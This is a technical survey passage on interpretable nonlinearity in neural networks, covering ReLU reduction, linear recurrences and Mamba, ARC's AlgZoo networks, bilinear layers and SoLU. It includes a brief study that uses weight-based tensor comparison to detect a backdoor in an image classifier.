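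SCAN, a test of combining known words in new ways, needed more nonlinearity than the other tasks. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads a command such as "run opposite left after walk right", and another, the decoder, produces the corresponding series of actions. Accuracy could reach 99% with a linear encoder if the decoder was sufficiently nonlinear, but it stayed below 80% with a linear decoder, whatever the encoder. In one successful combination, the decoder had only four ReLUs and started in different regions for commands with "and" than for commands with "after".

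Training difficulties probably explain the poor average performance of fully nonlinear networks. A ReLU unit can imitate a linear one by staying above zero, and Brenner and Koppe found that fully nonlinear networks often learned to do this. Their training losses on the copying task were also very irregular. When training went well, these networks could match or beat the others. The best network on the addition problem used only ReLUs, and the best fully nonlinear networks solved SCAN almost perfectly. Using only a few ReLUs therefore makes a good solution easier to find and to analyze, at least for networks of up to 128 units on tasks with clear switches. Language may mix memory and switching more closely.

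### Reducing a trained network

Training the smallest possible network directly often fails, even when a solution exists. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, instead start with a larger network and remove nonlinearities. They use the number of fixed points to calculate a lower bound on how many ReLUs must remain. An affine map has at most one isolated fixed point, so a network with $Q$ isolated fixed points needs at least $Q$ affine regions, and therefore at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLUs, rounded up. In the simplest layout, a two-bit memory has four stable states and five unstable fixed points between them, so it needs at least four ReLUs.

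Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an almost-linear network with ten ReLUs.
2. Record the regions it visits, and calculate which of them contain a fixed point.
3. Choose ReLUs to make linear, which merges neighboring regions, but never merge two regions that both contain a fixed point.
4. Retrain the network while changing each chosen ReLU gradually into $(1-a)\,\text{ReLU}(x) + a\,x$, with $a$ rising from 0 to 1.

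For the two-bit memory, this produced a minimal network in 92% of attempts, compared with 48% for direct training, and for a three-bit memory in 78%, compared with 29%. On simulated chaotic systems, success rose from 23% to 82% in the easiest case but only from 3% to 8% in the hardest case in the same family. In another system, it rose from 0% to 15%, and the reduced networks had only 22% of the fixed points in the right places. The reduced networks also generally had larger errors than the original networks. The method is therefore a good way to look for a simple description, but the resulting network still needs testing.

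### Moving the nonlinearity between the layers

Engineers arrived at linear recurrences for practical reasons. By 2023, state-space models such as S4, which have a linear recurrence, were doing very well on long sequences. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* describes an attempt to match them with ordinary recurrent networks, in which removing the activation function improved accuracy. Accuracy rose from 43.9% with tanh to 50.4% on ListOps, which involves nested operations on lists of numbers, from 69.9% to 72.2% on image classification, and by 1.9 and 0.2 points on two text tasks. On the two hardest tasks, neither version did better than guessing until the researchers also changed how they set the eigenvalues and normalized the state. A linear recurrence gives designers direct control over the eigenvalues and lets a computer process all the steps in parallel.

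*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (Orvieto, De and colleagues, 2024) proved that one linear recurrence followed by one MLP can approximate any sufficiently regular map from input sequences to output sequences. The recurrence stores the inputs without loss, and the MLP computes the answer from them. Suppose a recurrence has two units with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and receives the inputs 4 and then 2. Its units end at $4 + 2 = 6$ and $0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4$. Their difference, 2, is half the first input, so the first input was 4 and the second was $6 - 4 = 2$. With $N$ different eigenvalues, a linear map can recover $N$ inputs in the same way.

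The proof covers sequences up to a fixed length. Unless the inputs are redundant, the state and the MLP both have to grow with that length. Recovering the inputs can also greatly amplify small errors, and this amplification grows exponentially with the size of the state if the eigenvalues are real. Complex eigenvalues close to the unit circle avoid this. Real data is often redundant enough for a smaller state. Orvieto and colleagues trained a 256-unit recurrence from which they could reconstruct 784-pixel images almost perfectly.

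This design makes the memory easy to describe but can move everything that is hard to analyze into the MLP. Brenner and Koppe tried to limit this by allowing activation functions only after a model's last layer. With linear attention, these models copied sequences with over 95% accuracy, better than models with an activation function in every layer. With S4, all versions copied almost perfectly.

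Some of the models without activation functions also solved the addition problem. The linear attention results don't contradict the proof, because linear attention multiplies signals together and so is not linear in the proof's sense. The S4 result is harder to explain, because a stack of linear layers is itself linear. Something other than an activation function, such as a normalization layer, probably supplied the nonlinearity.

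### Gates in Mamba

In S4, the matrices of the recurrence are the same at every step. Mamba, a later state-space model that engineers also use for language, computes them from the current input:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The model can therefore vary how much of its memory it keeps at each token, using a step size $\Delta$ that it also computes from the input. If one coordinate has a decay rate of 1, its factor in $A_t$ is $e^{-\Delta}$. A step size of 0.1 then keeps about 90% of the old value, and a step size of 3 keeps about 5%.

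Once an analyst freezes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at their values on one input, the layer is linear. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses this to rewrite the layer as a form of attention. Output $t$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weight on input $j$ is

$$\alpha_{tj} = C_t\,A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j.$$

Suppose the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. If $A_2 = 0.9$ and $A_3 = 0.5$, the weights at the third step are 0.45, 0.5 and 1, and the output is $1.8 + 1 + 1 = 3.8$. Because there is no softmax, the weights don't have to add up to 1 and can be negative. Every token between two positions can block the earlier position's influence on the later one. For example, if a different second token lowered $A_2$ to 0.1, the weight on the first input would drop from 0.45 to 0.05.

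The rewriting produces roughly a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer has, too many to inspect one by one. Like frozen attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model kept or discarded something. The reason may be easier to find here, because the gates at a step depend on that step's input, while an attention score depends on two positions. In later layers, though, that input already contains information from earlier tokens.

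*MambaLRP* (2024) adapts relevance propagation to these models. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) lists the three parts of Mamba that cause problems for the standard method: the SiLU activation function, the recurrence with input-dependent matrices, and the gate that multiplies its output. Each multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, so the previous section's freezing and half-credit rules would handle all three. *MambaLIFT* (2026) instead explains an image model of this type by comparison with a reference input, as DeepLIFT does.

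Researchers have also begun to use the linear state more directly. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses a tool from control theory for determining how far inputs can steer a system's state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) identifies small subspaces that act as bottlenecks in Mamba and reports that steering the activations there consistently improved performance. It also proposes a redesigned model, but does not test the redesign's several changes separately. The causal tests on Mamba-2 in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) did not identify a unique circuit, which is a reason for caution about such findings.

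### What input-dependent gates still lack

Mamba's gates can solve the addition problem because the mark that should open the gate is part of the input, but they can't respond directly to the state. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how this limits what the model can compute. In their main example, a network reads a list of links between numbered nodes, sorted by starting node, with at most one link leaving each node. It has to decide whether a path leads from a given start to a given target.

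Suppose the links are 1→3, 2→5 and 3→4, and the path starts at 1. A network can solve this by storing the current node. It moves to 3 at the first link, ignores the second, and moves to 4 at the third. Whether it should follow a link depends on the stored node, so the state has to control the update. Merrill and colleagues prove that a single nonlinear recurrent layer can do this for lists of any length. Models with linear recurrences cannot, even with input-dependent matrices and several layers with MLPs between them. This second result assumes that a whole class of problems has no circuits much shallower than the best known ones, which is most likely true but unproved. The result is consistent with the universality theorem because that theorem allows the state to grow with sequence length.

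Every model did well on graphs of up to 100 nodes, the range used in training. On graphs of 101 to 300 nodes, the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a transformer became much less accurate.

Linear recurrences also differ in their update matrices. Those of DeltaNet and RWKV-7 mix the coordinates of the state, while Mamba's are diagonal. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can multiply long series of 3-by-3 matrices, which Mamba and transformers probably can't do for every length. The trained models mostly followed this pattern.

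Nonlinear recurrences are slower than transformers because more of their operations must run one after another. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate that the number of sequential operations is proportional to 16 to 20 for a transformer and 256 to 400 for a nonlinear recurrence. Linear recurrences are nearly as fast as transformers, so most current designs give up switching that depends on the state, the kind that makes the number of regions grow with every step.

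### Three networks from AlgZoo

Even very small networks can be hard to understand when their recurrence switches depending on its state. AlgZoo is a collection of such networks from ARC, a research organization that works on AI alignment theory. Its best-studied members are ReLU networks that take a sequence of random numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Hidden units | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
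|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC requires an explanation to let an analyst estimate the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. The explanation must also be short enough that the facts the analyst has to check contain no more information than training used to select the weights.

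The 10-parameter network meets this standard. Its output is linear in each of six regions. In four of them, one coefficient outweighs the other, which is enough to give the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are almost equal and opposite, so the output is nearly proportional to the difference between the two numbers. The slight mismatch between their sizes explains the network's rare errors. ARC counts about 40 bits in this explanation: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC considers this total a plausible match for the amount of selection in training.

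Checking every region doesn't scale. In the 432-parameter network, 16 ReLUs over ten steps have up to $2^{160}$ on-off patterns, and listing facts about each would take far more space than the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for neurons with a recognizable function. ReLUs are well suited to finding maxima because $\max(a, b) = a + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$, and ARC found neurons that track the largest number outside one position. It then built a network by hand from such features, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the hand-built version or estimate the trained network's accuracy.

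One reader of ARC's post has since found that the activity of four neurons is close to a linear function of the largest and second-largest numbers so far ($R^2$ of 0.992), with coefficients that change with the time since the largest number appeared. Another found that the pattern of active ReLUs is quite stable after a single large input, so the following steps can be multiplied into one linear map. The network thus seems to use far fewer regions than it could, as Brenner and Koppe found for theirs. However, these observations come from running the network and don't yet give an estimate of its accuracy.

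### Memory stored by magnitude

Bitcodes and regions describe how a network updates its state, but they don't show how the state represents what it stores. The GRUs studied by Csordás and colleagues are a difficult case. They read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units all learned to repeat at least 95% of sequences without error.

The smallest networks encode each token's position in the magnitude of its vector, much as the number 4.27 can store the digits 4, 2 and 7 in order. To read the digits back, one takes the leading digit, subtracts it, multiplies the rest by ten and repeats. The network's gates close gradually as it reads, so each token's vector enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. During recall, the largest vector determines the output. The network then receives that output as its next input and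 uses it to remove the token from the state, which leaves the next token's vector as the largest.

To test this, Csordás and colleagues edited the state to try to change one stored token, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. They compared three kinds of edit. The first replaced a subspace assigned to a single position, the second replaced subspaces assigned to pairs of neighboring tokens, and the third added the difference between two token vectors at the scale learned for that position.

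| Hidden units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the 64-unit networks, only the scaled edit works, and removing the exponential change in scale between positions reduces its accuracy to 21%. In the large networks, all three edits work. Groups of units in these networks close their gates sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own subspace. The scaled edit is flexible enough to imitate this, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores position by magnitude. The evidence that the small networks do so is that both linear edits fail on them.

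Limited space is a likely reason for the difference. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, while storage by magnitude needs only 30. The stored state is still roughly a sum of scaled token vectors, much like the state of a linear recurrence. A linear map can recover the inputs from such a sum if the state has enough dimensions, as in the proof by Orvieto and colleagues. With only 64 dimensions, the network relies on having just 30 possible tokens and removes the stored tokens one at a time. Linear and MLP probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed the tokens in order was almost perfect.

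This kind of storage suits tasks that require reading items back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs. They suspect it could also appear in state-space models and transformers, where many features must share limited space, but they did not test this.

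## Designing layers whose nonlinearity can be taken apart

The methods described so far start from a trained model and work around its nonlinearities. Someone training a new model can instead choose nonlinearities that are easier to analyze. A leading candidate is the bilinear MLP layer, whose only nonlinear step is multiplying two linear functions of its input. An analyst can multiply out this layer exactly, with the same weights for every input, and so doesn't need a surrogate or a transcoder.

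### A layer that only multiplies

For an input vector $x$, a bilinear MLP layer computes

$$y = P\big((W_1 x) \odot (W_2 x)\big).$$

The SwiGLU layers in many current language models have the same three matrices, but they apply an activation function to $W_1 x$ before the multiplication. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using layers without that function to make models easier to understand. Engineers had already tested such layers for performance.

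Before the final matrix $P$, entry $i$ of the product is

$$(W_1x)_i\,(W_2x)_i = \sum_{j,k} B_{ijk}\,x_j x_k, \qquad B_{ijk} = (W_1)_{ij}\,(W_2)_{ik}.$$

The numbers $B_{ijk}$ form a third-order tensor, which is like a matrix but with three indices. It holds one weight for each combination of an output and two inputs, and these weights don't depend on the input values.

Sharkey compares a bilinear layer with a ReLU layer by writing both in the form $m(x) \odot Wx$. In a ReLU layer, $m(x)$ is 1 for each active neuron and 0 for the rest, and in general one can find it only by running the layer. In a bilinear layer, $m(x)$ is $W_1 x$. Since this is linear, an analyst can trace it back to earlier components.

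Path expansion can therefore continue through the layer. In a one-layer transformer with 12 heads, the product has 169 terms, as many as a second-layer attention score: 1 pairs the embedding with itself, 24 pair the embedding with a head, and 144 pair two heads (or a head with itself). The analyst still has to freeze the attention patterns. Each term also belongs to a pair of sources, and the algebra doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

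### Reading a layer through its eigenvectors

The full tensor is too large to read entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyze one output direction at a time:

1. Choose a direction $u$ in the layer's output, such as the unembedding vector of a token.
2. Combine the tensor's weights into an interaction matrix $Q$, so that the output along $u$ is $x^\top Q x$.
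3. Replace $Q$ with $\tfrac12(Q + Q^\top)$. This makes the matrix symmetric without changing the output, because $x_jx_k$ and $x_kx_j$ are the same number.
4. Compute the eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the symmetric matrix.

The output along $u$ is then exactly

$$u \cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term involves only one eigenvector. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few squared terms give a good approximation, and researchers call the interaction matrix low-rank.

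The simplest interesting case is a layer that computes $x_1 x_2$. Its symmetric interaction matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue $+\tfrac12$ belongs to the sum direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$ to the difference direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The formula becomes

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

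| Input | Sum term | Difference term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (3, −2) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |

The two terms cancel when only one input is active, and the sum term is larger when both are active with the same sign. The layer therefore behaves like an AND gate for nonnegative inputs.

Squaring also has a drawback. An eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite, so a single eigenvector can stand for two different things. And a layer without biases can only compute products, so doubling its input always quadruples its output. Adding biases $b$ and $c$ gives

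$$(W_1x+b)\odot(W_2x+c) = W_1x\odot W_2x + (c\odot W_1x + b\odot W_2x) + b\odot c,$$

which includes a linear and a constant part. The eigenvector method still works if the analyst appends a constant 1 to the input. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not hurt performance.

### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer. A network had to label an image of a handwritten digit "True" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark reversed. Other researchers had already worked out this rule from a conventional network, but they had needed the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, the interaction matrix for "True" minus "False" had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. The task suits the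 method unusually well because a squared dot product is large for both a pattern and its opposite, which is nearly the labeling rule.

On ordinary digit recognition, the strongest eigenvectors for each digit looked like whole digits or characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, two of them detected the horizontal top stroke at different heights. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser legs. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reported that keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced the network's accuracy by less than 1%.

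The pictures were this clear only when the researchers added random noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors gave large weights to rarely used pixels near the border, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used this defect to test their reading of the weights. They built a faint pattern from the border pixels, without running the network, that was meant to make it mistake other digits for a chosen one. Adding this pattern to the images caused more of these mistakes than adding a shuffled version of it.

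### Language models

The best-developed language example is about negation, which a model that only adds up word scores can't handle. It comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In the fourth layer, one sparse autoencoder feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the logits of "good", "safe" and "nice". The interaction weights show that the layer computes this feature through a strong interaction between negation features and features that predict negative words, neither of which has much effect by itself. When the model would otherwise predict "bad", a preceding "not" makes it favor "good".

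The interaction matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues far larger in magnitude than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like the two eigenvalues for $x_1x_2$. An estimate using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

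They also ran a broader test on this model and two others, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. On tokens where a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. That is impressive for two directions out of hundreds, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

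The result also depends on how well the autoencoder is trained. In another test on the largest model, with a wider autoencoder, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59 as training length increased 16-fold, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The features in deep models come from data, so these analyses do not rely on weights alone.

A one-layer model gets closer to that goal, because the unembedding supplies its output directions. Without running the model, Pearce and colleagues could list the words most likely to come before "girl" ("little", "young") and after it ("named", "who"). For predicting a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one attention head corresponded to a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon. The eigenvectors were harder to interpret, and the researchers looked at text that activated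 them. For the word "swim", one eigenvector responded to aquatic animals. The strongest positive one responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, the latter apparently because "swim" can begin "swimsuit".

Eigenvectors of one matrix must also be orthogonal, although the model's concepts need not be. Working with pairs of features avoids this restriction but produces many weights. The six-layer model's autoencoders have 2,048 features, which form about 2.1 million pairs for every output feature. Only 30 features are active on any token, so at most 465 of those pairs matter there, but an explanation covering all inputs must account for the rest.

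### What bilinear layers cost in performance

Noam Shazeer compared activation functions in 2020 using transformers with about 120 million parameters. Sharkey reports that bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GeLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU in their six-layer story model. With the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% less data to match the bilinear result. With the same training time, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU, because the bilinear layers ran faster. Choosing bilinear layers over SwiGLU therefore raises the loss only slightly when data is plentiful.

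An existing model can also be converted. SwiGLU uses the function $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Setting $\beta$ to 0 turns this into $x/2$, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 during the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small raised the loss by a similar amount. Unlike the LayerNorm experiments, this conversion didn't depend on a gradual schedule. In an earlier test by Pearce and colleagues, setting $\beta$ to 0 immediately gave the same final loss as lowering it gradually.

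Bilinear layers have a clearer disadvantage in image classifiers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) trained networks with one to four bilinear layers to recognize house numbers in photographs. The paper's table shows their accuracy 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below that of ReLU networks at every depth, although the abstract describes the two as equal. Repeated passes over the same data improved the ReLU networks but sometimes did not improve the bilinear ones, so longer training may not close the gap when data is scarce.

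As a compromise, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) keep an activation function but make it nearly linear for small values. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, they replace the gate value $g$ with approximately $g/(1+0.5|g|)$. On pictures of clothing, this network reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a bilinear network and 86.8% for SwiGLU. In a four-layer story model, five activation functions, including the bilinear layer, all had final losses between 1.902 and 1.907, so that experiment hardly distinguishes them.

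With this compromise, the analysis is no longer exact. The layer turns a gate value of 2 into 1 and a value of 10 into 1.67, but the eigenvectors are computed as if the second output were five times the first. Abohwo and Mosen found that the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. This suggests that the two networks respond to similar patterns, but it doesn't show how accurately the eigenvectors predict the altered layer's output.

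### Stacking bilinear layers

One bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree 2. A second layer doubles the degree to 4, and $L$ layers can reach degree $2^L$. If the layers have biases, all the lower degrees also appear. The three-layer house-number network can therefore reach degree 8. It uses vectors of 256 entries plus a constant, so a tensor describing the whole network would need $257^8$, or about $2\times10^{19}$, weights for each output.

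Applying the eigenvector method one layer at a time also multiplies the number of eigenvectors. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, and each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions, a two-layer network has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. Pearce and colleagues could still describe their two-layer digit network because each digit had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer, but they don't expect this approach to scale to large models.

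Dooms and colleagues avoid constructing the whole tensor. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Starting from the input, rewrite each layer in orthogonal directions and move whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. At every intermediate vector, rank the directions by how much they contribute to the tensor of the complete network.
3. Remove the weakest directions.

In the house-number network, the researchers could remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. The whole-network ranking was essential. When they decomposed each layer separately, the intermediate vectors had between 83 and 229 effective dimensions, a count based on how evenly importance was spread. That count fell to between 2 and 13 when they took the other layers into account.

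The simplified network was also mostly linear in its first two layers. Interactions with the constant, which are linear in the input, made up about 90% of the size of those layers' weights. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels through linear maps, which produced recognizable digits. A purely linear classifier got only 23% of the images right, so the remaining products were essential. The researchers expect deeper models to have interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret.

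### Removing softmax from attention as well

Replacing the MLP layers leaves softmax attention in place. Bilinear attention replaces each head's pattern with the product of two sets of scores:

$$A_{ij} = (q_i\cdot k_j)\,(q_i'\cdot k_j').$$

If one set of scores for three positions is 2, 1 and 0 and the other is 1, 3 and 2, the weights are their products, 2, 3 and 0. As in linear attention, raising one position's weight doesn't lower the others. The head's output has degree 5, because the two scores contribute two factors each and the value contributes one.

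Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters, one for each pairing of softmax or bilinear attention with SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of text to reach a loss of 3.0, though bilinear attention also added about 10% more parameters. Riggs counted batches instead of time, which ignores that softmax attention ran faster because it had optimized code. Allowing for such uncertainties, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

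In models the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. More runs are needed to tell whether bilinear transformers improve with scale or whether the settings at 500 million parameters just suited them better. Bilinear attention is also less expressive, because the rank of its pattern matrix cannot exceed $d^2$ for heads of $d$ dimensions, while a softmax pattern has no such limit. However, its compute can grow in proportion to the length of the text, so with heads of 128 dimensions it needs less compute than softmax attention beyond roughly 16,000 tokens.

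Even a fully bilinear transformer is too complex to manage as a polynomial. One layer with both kinds of block can multiply the degree by 10, so 12 layers can reach a degree of a trillion. In 2022, the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried to break ordinary networks into terms of different degrees. Riggs says the number of terms grew exponentially and would do so in bilinear transformers too. Normalization adds another complication because dividing by a vector's length is not a polynomial operation. Riggs's models also normalize the queries and keys, which Riggs acknowledges doesn't fit the tensor description. For the house-number networks, the researchers avoided the problem by using a single average divisor, which they folded into the weights after training.

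### Comparing whole networks from their weights

Some properties of a high-degree polynomial can be computed without listing its terms. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute how similar two multilinear networks are, meaning networks built only from linear maps and products. Their measure is the cosine similarity between the networks' complete tensors, adjusted so that rearranging the weights without changing the function doesn't affect the score. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. The algorithm computes the score one layer at a time, without building the complete tensors.

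The measure needs no test data, so the researchers used it to look for a backdoor. They took a house-number classifier and continued training it on images of which 10% had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, without any visible loss of accuracy on normal images. They then scored how sharply each measure separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor training:

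| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices directly | 0.15 |
| Complete tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensors for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. The tensor comparison found the change and linked it to the right digit without that knowledge, but it needed a copy of the network from before the attack and didn't identify the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments give stronger evidence that the method can detect changes than that it can attribute them to particular components. They also applied the measure to 101 saved versions of a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, where it showed distinct phases of training that other measures didn't clearly separate.

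A tensor can describe a standard transformer too, but only for one input at a time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes TensorLens, a method that rewrites all of a transformer's attention, MLP, normalization and residual steps as one input-dependent tensor. For a text of 100 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, this tensor would have about 168 billion entries. Like a detached Jacobian, it gives a different linear map for each text, whereas a multilinear model's weights are the same for all texts. The survey counts only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability.

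### SoLU and cleaner neurons

A different way to redesign an MLP layer is to make its neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GeLU with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax in SoLU shrinks a neuron's activation more when other neurons are also strongly active. An input of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, while $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which has the same length, shrinks to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. This encourages the model to give each feature its own neuron instead of spreading it across many. Individual neurons therefore matter more to the analyst than they do in a bilinear layer, whose tensor can be rewritten in any set of directions.

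SoLU alone made neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed as if they were 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored performance, so that models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. In a blinded test of 60 neurons from each model, the researchers spent a minute or two per neuron looking at the text that most strongly activated it. They found a plausible pattern for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models with 1 to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models.

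In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the improvement is not due to SoLU alone.

The extra LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. It divides by the size of the whole vector, so it scales suppressed activity back up:

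$$\text{LN}(x \odot \text{softmax}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \odot e^x).$$

The softmax's division doesn't affect what the next layer receives, but it changes the activations an analyst sees before the LayerNorm. Features spread over many neurons can therefore look negligible in those activations and still influence the model.

To check this, one of the researchers examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. Among weak activations, examples selected after the LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated to it than those selected before. The test was informal and covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which group each example came from. But the result is consistent with the loss in performance without LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU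 probably makes some features easier to see while hiding others.

The researchers later became more pessimistic about the interpretability test. It uses a neuron's strongest activations, which show only whether the neuron has one meaning when it is highly active. A design that encourages strong activations to have one meaning can therefore improve the score even if weaker activations still mix several.
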